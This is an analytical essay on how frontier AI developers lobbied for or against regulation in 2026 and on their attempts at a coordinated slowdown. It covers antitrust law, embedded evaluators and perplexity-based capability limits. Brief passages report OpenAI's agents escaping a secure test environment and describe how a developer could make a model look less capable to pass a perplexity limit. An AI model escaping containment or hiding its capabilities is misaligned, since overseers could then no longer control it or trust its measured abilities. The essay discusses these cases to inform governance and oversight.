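Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary safety policies would help build support for laws strict enough to keep the risk low. Williams and Freund describe these policies as a foundation for new laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky saw little interest in laws that would require expensive safeguards or a pause.

One reader replied that frontier developers are responsible for building political will, and that Amodei had weakened it by dismissing a pause in his essays. In the reader's deliberately exaggerated example, Anthropic would announce that a pause was possible and desirable and should be the world's main plan. Karnofsky thought the evidence pointed the other way, because there had been even less appetite for an immediate slowdown than for the conditional rules he favoured. He took this as stronger evidence against campaigns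 for a pause than against his own approach. Neither side can prove its case, because no leading developer has asked legislators for a pause and been refused.

Williams and Freund make a narrower argument that doesn't depend on guessing how legislators would have responded. They agree that the collective action problem is real. They argue that if only strong regulation can solve it, and existing regulation is too weak, then by Anthropic's own logic the company should push harder for stronger rules. In early 2026 they thought it was doing too little, though they recognised the political climate was difficult.

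The same argument applies with more force to a company that says competition prevents it from being careful but opposes laws that would bind its competitors. The company can still object that a particular bill is badly written. But if it has helped defeat several bills, it can't reasonably treat the absence of a law as something outside its control.

### Four developers and five fights

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train, was the first big test. It would have required developers of these models to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta warned that it would discourage companies from releasing open models.

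Anthropic asked for changes to the bill. Wiener dropped a planned regulator and the attorney general's power to sue a company for poor safety practices before they had led to a disaster. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the amendments, because Wiener said they addressed the company's core concerns. The evidence that developers influenced the veto is much weaker. Newsom vetoed the bill after several developers had lobbied against it, but members of Congress had opposed it too, and his stated reason was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The order of events doesn't show whose objections persuaded him.

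Two years later, Amodei explained his mixed feelings in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic had learned from its own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can direct 95 per cent of a company's compliance work to things that matter little, while missing some of the largest risks. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy, so he favoured starting with transparency. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and legislators could use this information to write stricter rules later.

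Three states have passed laws of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Anthropic supported all three laws, and Amodei says it helped to pass them, but they might have passed without its support.

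OpenAI also welcomed the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it in December 2025, while asking for a federal law. By then the maximum fine for a first violation had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Industry lobbying may explain the cut, but showing that would require drafts, letters or testimony from the negotiators.

The fifth fight was over whether states should be allowed to make such rules. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models. The House of Representatives then voted to ban most state AI regulation for ten years. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December the administration told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (2025)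 argues for a national approach, in which companies would test new technology under supervision and regulators would learn by trial and error.

Fifty sets of state rules would be a burden, and a strong federal law would be better than most of them. But if Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, careless companies face fewer limits. OpenAI has at least said what it would like instead. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint for a federal framework that the company published in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. In 2023 Altman asked senators for an agency to license the most capable models, but in 2025 he told them that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

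| Developer | Asked for | Opposed | Federal lobbying in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A single federal framework | SB 1047 | $2.22 million, January to June |
| Anthropic | Transparency laws, then mandatory testing | The first version of SB 1047; the ten-year ban on state laws | $3.53 million, January to June |
| Google | Federal rules overriding state laws on frontier models | SB 1047 | About $6.5 million, January to June |
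| Meta | Lighter state regulation | SB 1047; the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | $5.9 million, July to September |

### What the spending records show

OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending in the first half of the year and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, according to Financial Times figures reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent more than any other big technology company in the third quarter. That was slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent in the previous six months. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* counts about $37 million in lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

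These totals indicate little about what the companies wanted. Google and Meta also lobby on privacy, advertising and competition law, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips. Federal filings list the bills a company discussed but not which side it took, so they don't distinguish Anthropic's spending in support of mandatory testing from another company's spending against it.

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. A *super PAC* is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, while the other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's largest donors included the investors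 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

The Brockmans had promised the super PAC $50 million (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). After intense criticism, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Semafor, which obtained internal messages, credits employees with forcing the decision (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). If so, staff who stayed at a frontier developer changed how one of its leaders used his money in politics, even though they had no say over the law itself.

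Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. OpenAI had welcomed the act, but its president, Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future with his own money. A legislator deciding whether to write a similar bill would probably pay more attention to the campaign against Bores than to OpenAI's welcome.

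Anthropic donated to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to Public First's super PACs. In July Anthropic (2026) announced a second donation of $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million, more than eleven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. The company said that neither donation could be used to influence an election, but this restriction matters less than it seems to, because money for policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Anthropic's employees can also give to candidates of both parties through a separate committee (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

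In 2026, groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation had large sums of money. Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Leading the Future, on the other side, had started with about $100 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that wasn't true in 2026.

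### Companies do not decide elections

The 2026 elections suggest that AI developers can't choose who sits in Congress. If they could, they would be responsible for nearly everything it did about AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, and he still lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future didn't get an opponent of regulation either.

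In November, Leading the Future also lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

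Such spending is meant to deter legislators as well as to win seats. Sledge explains that the AI networks copied a cryptocurrency super PAC, which built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules. The threat works when a legislator decides not to introduce a bill, which no campaign record would show. The losses in November should make the threat less frightening next time.

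Advertisements funded by AI super PACs often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". If a candidate won with such messages, a developer couldn't cite the result as evidence that the public opposed regulating AI.

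### When advocacy can backfire

A developer that asks loudly for regulation can also damage its own cause. Karnofsky thought if Anthropic paused alone and raised the alarm, it would look deluded in the political climate of early 2026, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He added that a company in the lead is better placed to propose a truce than one that seems to be losing. Amodei has complained that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" or trying to write rules that favor itself.

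Suspicion is reasonable whenever a company helps draft its own regulations. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that governments need AI expertise that AI companies don't own. Anthropic could avoid some of the problem by paying for independent research and letting others argue for the laws, but its critics would then complain about hidden influence.

The risk of a backlash gives a developer good reason to choose its methods carefully, but little reason to oppose a bill. It also doesn't explain why a developer would ask for less regulation than it thinks necessary. In July 2023 Amodei told senators that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, as cars and aeroplanes do. But in 2024 and 2025 Anthropic mostly campaigned for transparency rules because, as he wrote in June 2026, "they have felt like all that was possible".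 He may have been right about what could pass. But legislators may conclude that modest rules are enough when the developer most associated with safety asks for nothing stronger.

### Amodei's proposals of June and November

In June Amodei again compared AI with aeroplanes. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security. He proposed that an independent body be required to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, or a private organisation that the government licensed and inspected. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable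 risk.

Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and said it would back the proposal with substantial money. Amodei also allowed for stricter rules later, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear weapons material more than aeroplanes.

By November he wanted more. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles, three of which go beyond testing and disclosure:

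| Principle | What every frontier developer would have to do | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each new frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes regular risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to a government agency or licensed tester, and obey if the government blocks them | Tests its models and invites outside evaluators, who can't block anything |
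| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access that employees have | Has given METR staff such access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Perhaps wait before using a much more capable model to develop later ones | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | Keep to a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Has delayed one training run by at least six weeks |

The second principle would do the most to turn a conditional commitment into a legal duty. Anthropic's conditional promises in its safety policy require it to delay only if it has strong evidence about its competitors. Under this law, the government would decide whether a model's risk was acceptable, and a competitor's poor safeguards would be no excuse. The June proposal covered only deployment, but the November version would also let the government stop training and internal use. That would close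 a large gap, since thieves can steal an unreleased model and a model can escape during testing.

The speed limit and the pacing rule would work in a similar way. Anthropic would fall behind its rivals if it alone waited 14 days, but if the law required everyone to wait, no American company would fall behind another. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators would also be legally required, but a company could comply with both and still build something dangerous. They would help mainly by letting the government and other developers see how careful each company was.

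Much depends on details that Amodei left open. He calls the principles an early outline, and they don't define unacceptable risk, set a waiting period or give a figure for how fast AI may advance. A weak standard would achieve little, even though it would bind everyone equally. American law also can't directly stop a Chinese company, so Amodei would combine it with tighter export controls. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with little time needed to set it up, so lack of preparation isn't the obstacle.

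Politics is the harder part. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate after seeing how inaction hurt them. Karnofsky's forecast could therefore hold for another two years. But AI regulation went from having little political support in February to being near the top of the Senate's agenda by November, which is a good reason not to base a permanent policy on such a forecast.

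### The bill that would ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. According to the magazine Reason (2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that the list of traits is broad enough to criminalise systems that already exist.

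The leading developers prefer limits to a ban. Amodei still opposes a pause. On the day he published his five principles, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, to be raised as safeguards improved. Anthropic and OpenAI can support regulation in general and still oppose this bill because they disagree with its aim.

Casar and Amodei agree more on a narrower idea. Casar said in November that his priority for the next Congress was a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Amodei's fourth principle is also meant to prevent this, but only in its full form, where people are no longer involved. Anthropic already uses AI for a growing share of its research, so much would depend on how the ban defined recursive self-improvement. If Casar's bill banned only the full form, Anthropic would find it hard to explain not supporting the bill.

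### How to check that a developer tried

In a few years a developer may say that it wanted stronger rules and couldn't get them. Outsiders could check this if the developer had left a record that included:

- **A bill, with numbers in it.** Anthropic's June proposal is specific enough for legislators to use. Its November principles aren't yet.
- **Its position on every major AI bill**, including private letters and requested amendments. This would supply what lobbying disclosures leave out.
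- **What it thinks is necessary as well as what it thinks can pass.** Otherwise nobody can tell a company that was refused strong rules from one that never asked for them.
- **Support for rules that would cost it something.** A transparency law that requires what a company already does is useful, but supporting it takes little courage.
- **An account of its leaders' and trade associations' political money.** A company can't claim credit for a letter in favour of a law while its president pays to defeat the law's author.

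Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends policies that don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A developer that blames competition for the risks it takes should especially support such policies. It should also defend state laws until Congress passes a law at least as strong, because a promise of future federal rules doesn't bind anyone in the meantime.

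Anthropic has the best record of the four, with public support for three state laws, a published federal proposal and $40 million behind its policy campaign. Its record is weakest for the period when it asked for less regulation than Amodei had told the Senate was needed. OpenAI has published a federal blueprint, but its president's donations worked against that blueprint. Google and Meta have mainly sought to limit what states can require, so they have little basis for calling weak regulation inevitable. If Congress takes up a bill in 2027 that lets the government block a dangerous model, all four will have to decide whether to support it before its passage is certain.

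## Developers' attempts to slow down together in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers asked their rivals, mostly in public, whether they would hold back, which makes the year a rough test of how fixed those rivals' behaviour is. By early December the leading companies had changed what they said about slowing down, and two of them had let outsiders in to watch them work. But no two developers had announced a binding promise to each other to build more slowly.

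### Anthropic's offer in June

On 4 June, four months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Anthropic wrote that this was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for, and described what might persuade the company to slow down.

Anthropic's evidence came partly from its own staff's work. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its main codebase. In one experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 hours of combined work. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to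 full-sized models.

Anthropic thought a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible, and wanted the world to have the option. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers could check on each other and others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) overstated this as urging an industry-wide pause. Anthropic was predicting what it would do under conditions that did not yet exist, which is weaker than even a conditional commitment.

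A pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Anthropic pointed out that countries had built verification systems before, for example for a treaty on nuclear missiles, but that this had taken decades.

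It also warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Large data centres are hard to conceal, but a satellite photograph of one can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a new model. To find out, inspectors would need access to the chips' records or to the people who run them.

### The employees' statement in July

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number later rose to 1,386. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and neither they nor their employers were bound by their signatures.

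The signatories included Amodei; Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Who signed matters more than how many people did, because these signatories help decide how fast their companies move and can't easily say that other people set the pace of the race.

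John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Before July, Pachocki and Kaplan might each have wanted a slowdown but assumed the other would never agree to one. Afterwards, each could see that the other had signed. In an assurance game this could change what they do, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by racing.

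OpenAI also responded as a company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes its statement that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. This wording left OpenAI free to decide that the time hadn't come. Schulman wanted more, and said the laboratories should voluntarily start designing the tools before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who signed later, warned that pacing would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

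### Three steps in September

On 12 September Amodei turned the general idea into a plan with three steps. He said the steps didn't have to happen strictly in order and that some might be much harder than others.

| Step | Who would have to act | Who was bound in September | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access much like an employee's | Each developer | Anthropic, by its own promise | The evaluators can say whether they have the access |
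| Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government support where the law is an obstacle | Nobody | Evaluators inside every company |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The US and other democratic governments | Nobody | Amodei listed this as an unsolved challenge |

So the only promise in force was Anthropic's, to let itself be watched, and it did not limit how fast Anthropic could train new models. All the limits on speed were in the later steps, which needed somebody else's agreement.

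The heads of three of Anthropic's main rivals responded favourably on the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026): Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok chatbot. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards.

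Some of the cooperation had already begun. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The rivals praised the proposal, but it is much less clear what they would do, because praising an essay does not commit a company to act and none of the three publicly named a limit or a date.

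Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its AI agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. The pause shows that a leading developer can halt training on its own when it has a pressing reason. But OpenAI was responding to an accident in its own systems, so the pause isn't evidence that it would slow down because Anthropic had.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and claimed that efforts to limit AI are part of a "conspiracy". His opposition mattered because Amodei's second step required the government's help with competition law.

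### Why competitors can't simply agree

American antitrust law restricts agreements between companies more than decisions a company makes alone. OpenAI would usually break no antitrust law by delaying its next model from March to June on its own, but if it agreed with Google that both would wait until June, the two companies might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

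Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, or illegal *per se*, because these almost always hurt customers. Price fixing is the best-known example, and agreeing to restrict output is another because it has much the same effect. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake half as much bread, they can charge more for each loaf without discussing the price.

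Antitrust law protects competition over quality as well as output, so an agreement to improve AI models more slowly could raise antitrust concerns even if customers could still use the existing models as much as they liked. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without a trial.

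The companies would reply that they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering work would be dangerous. The court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could argue that their case is different because a slowdown is a technical safety standard, which courts are more likely to judge under the rule of reason. That argument becomes weaker the more the agreement resembles a promise not to build better models before a set date.

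### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They are asking for an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

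Stan reports that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say that the companies made the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as the acceptance and Lehane's remark as the confirmation.

The plaintiffs also use the companies' discussion of the law against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's remark shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's shows they meant to go ahead anyway. If courts accepted this argument, an executive who openly asked whether a safety agreement was legal would be creating evidence for a lawsuit, so careful companies would have a reason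 not to discuss the question openly.

No ruling on these allegations had been reported by early December. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since several executives can like the same essay without agreeing to anything. They would also have to show that they suffered a loss, which may be harder because Anthropic, for one, released a more capable model in November.

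The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if the most powerful companies control its safety through "private self-serving agreements". According to Fortune, the plaintiffs object to the companies going ahead without regulation or an antitrust exemption, but not to their asking for either.

### The request for an exemption

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That seems to go beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei proposed in September.

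In business, a *moat* is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that are legally allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily discuss prices too, and a few large firms could write safety standards that a small one can't afford to meet.

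But a slowdown that applied only to the leaders would give developers a few months behind a chance to catch up. The accusation that a slowdown protects the leaders from competition fits an agreement that also held back smaller firms, or one that the leaders enforced by denying those firms chips or customers. Congress could guard against such agreements by exempting only specific safety measures from antitrust law, requiring the companies to publish what they agreed, and ending the exemption after a year or two unless it voted to renew it.

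Some cooperation may not need an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Miller says several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

American law does protect some kinds of cooperation more than others:

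- Competitors may lobby the government together, so they can ask for a law that would slow all of them down.
- They can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may reply that it has no present intention of challenging it. This doesn't stop customers from suing.
- Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that register a project normally risk paying only the actual damages. Congress wrote the law to help competitors do research together, though, so it is a poor fit for a promise to do less research.
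- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The administration would have to want the agreement.

These routes suit shared safety research and common tests much better than they suit a limit on speed. Developers therefore have little control over the legal obstacle to a joint limit, even if they all act together, but Congress could remove it and the administration could reduce it.

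### The White House accord

On 29 September the White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says that it advocated steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The accord probably did not make such evaluators compulsory, since he was still asking Congress to do so in November.

The accord still made it easier for developers to take the first of Amodei's steps. The White House had encouraged companies to let evaluators in, and a company could do so without an agreement with any competitor. Outsiders could check which developers announced evaluators and on what terms. OpenAI announced its own evaluators about six weeks later, though it may have planned them before the accord.

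The administration was therefore willing to encourage outside checks on developers, but not to give them legal cover for slowing down together.

### What evaluators add to a promise

Without embedded evaluators, outsiders mostly learn what a company decides to tell them. Anthropic had already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

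Evaluators matter even more when one company's promise depends on another's. Suppose two developers agree to slow down for a three-month trial, and one thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is keeping the agreement. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer should slow down only if that chance is above 50 per cent, so this developer would go back to racing when the trial ended.

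Now suppose an evaluator inside the rival would discover and report cheating 70 per cent of the time, and would never accuse an honest company. Three months pass without a report. At the start, there was a 40 per cent chance that the rival would be honest and an 18 per cent chance (30 per cent of 60) that it would cheat without being reported. The chance that it has been honest is now 40 out of 58, or about 69 per cent, which is enough to justify continuing.

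If the rival could delay or censor evaluators' reports so that only 20 per cent of cheating came to light in time, the same absence of reported cheating would raise the chance that the rival was keeping its promise to only about 45 per cent, and the developer would race. The terms on which evaluators work can therefore determine whether a promise holds, even if both companies would like to keep it.

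Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI set out its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026):

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | Mid-November |
| Evaluators | Six staff from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's for METR, less for other evaluators | Within a scope agreed with each group |
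| Publication | No company veto over METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |

OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations with different skills, while Anthropic's gives one organisation a wider view. The wider view is probably more useful for checking a promise about speed, because an assessor who has agreed to assess only the behaviour of one finished model might never hear about a secret training run for the next one.

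Delays are also a bigger problem for detecting cheating on a slowdown than for ordinary safety research. A report of cheating may be worthless if it comes three months late, because the company could have gained a three-month lead by then, whereas a study of how models deceive people would still be useful.

Redactions may not do much to stop a rival from checking on a slowdown. METR published its broadest conclusions from the October assessment despite Anthropic's heavy redactions. A rival mainly needs to know whether the company kept its promise, and it can learn that without seeing the research secrets that would prove it, though it then has to trust METR. METR's work inside both companies helps, as long as its staff don't pass one company's secrets to the other.

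Evaluators could also reduce the antitrust problem, since competitors wouldn't have to show each other their plans, but they can't remove it, because a neutral checker doesn't make an agreement to restrict output any more legal. And the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't report on what Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI or a Chinese laboratory is doing.

### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

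On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also made a proposal, suggesting that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

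OpenAI's proposal was more definite than anything it had said in July. It started from how capable a model is, whereas Amodei's plan put more weight on how fast capabilities advance. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating *when* AI above a specified capability level is developed, which covers both ideas. But OpenAI was only proposing an agreement, so neither it nor any other company was bound.

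Any such agreement needs a way to measure capability, and Pachocki suggested *perplexity*. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Its perplexity depends on the probabilities p₁, p₂, … , pₙ that it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so to limit capability, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity.

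Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that anyone with access to the model can calculate quickly. It also tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, so they can roughly predict before a training run whether the finished model will break the limit.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For example, a model that has learned through practice to break into computer networks may be no better than before at predicting the next word of a newspaper article.

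He also thought the measure would be easy to game. Under such a limit, a developer would want its model to look worse than it is. It could, for example, mix random guesses into the model's predictions during the test and remove them afterward. If this halved the probability of every correct word, the perplexity in the example would double from 4 to 8. Evaluators with enough access could catch this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

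Kaplan's third objection was that the limit would push laboratories towards more *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. Developers mostly use it after pretraining, when a perplexity limit wouldn't restrict them much. If post-training is already enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, as the AI Futures Project found plausible, the limit might slow pretraining, the easiest stage to measure, while developers put more effort into post-training, which is harder to control.

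These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but weaker against using it alongside other measures, such as the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, the length of tasks a model can complete, and how much it speeds up AI research. Each added measure would make cheating harder but give the companies more to argue about. The companies would still need someone to decide when a developer's safeguards were adequate, which Anthropic had listed in June among the questions to be settled for a credible pause.

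Within four days of OpenAI suggesting a measure, its closest rival had published its own figures and a detailed criticism. The two companies were at least arguing about how to write a limit, though neither had said what number it would accept.

### Whether it was a sales pitch

Some critics think all this was aimed mainly at investors. Nolan pointed out that Anthropic made its June proposal while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that says its product may soon be powerful enough to need international controls is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of its delay and its waiting period for new models.

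The rise in the share price after the announcement of a six-week delay shows that the news didn't frighten investors, but not why Anthropic announced it. Developers often cite pressure from shareholders as a reason they can't slow down. The rise suggests that shareholders may tolerate short delays better than executives assume. A delay of a year would be a harder test, and so would a delay while a rival was visibly taking customers.

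Investors' approval might also mean that the steps were too small to cost much. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, while Parekh notes that Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Amodei would presumably answer that a company can wait longer when its competitors have to wait too.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to do what its mission required. Mowshowitz thinks this is only sometimes true. The better test is what developers do when they have much to lose by showing restraint, and there were few examples in 2026 of a company losing much by slowing down. But some of what developers did that year is hard to explain as advertising alone. Anthropic, for example, agreed to let METR publish criticism that the company can't veto, which was a risk to take five weeks before its share sale.

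### What had changed by December

| | Position in early December 2026 | Who could change it further |
|---|---|---|
| **Moved** | | |
| Public positions | The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had all supported some form of pacing | Each leader alone |
| Access for evaluators | Outsiders were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, on different terms | Each developer alone; Congress for all of them |
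| Voluntary controls | Anthropic had delayed one training run and adopted a 14-day wait; OpenAI had delayed a launch and paused training after accidents | Each developer alone |
| **Had not moved** | | |
| A binding joint limit | None announced, and no agreed measure of capability | Developers together, if the law allows it; Congress |
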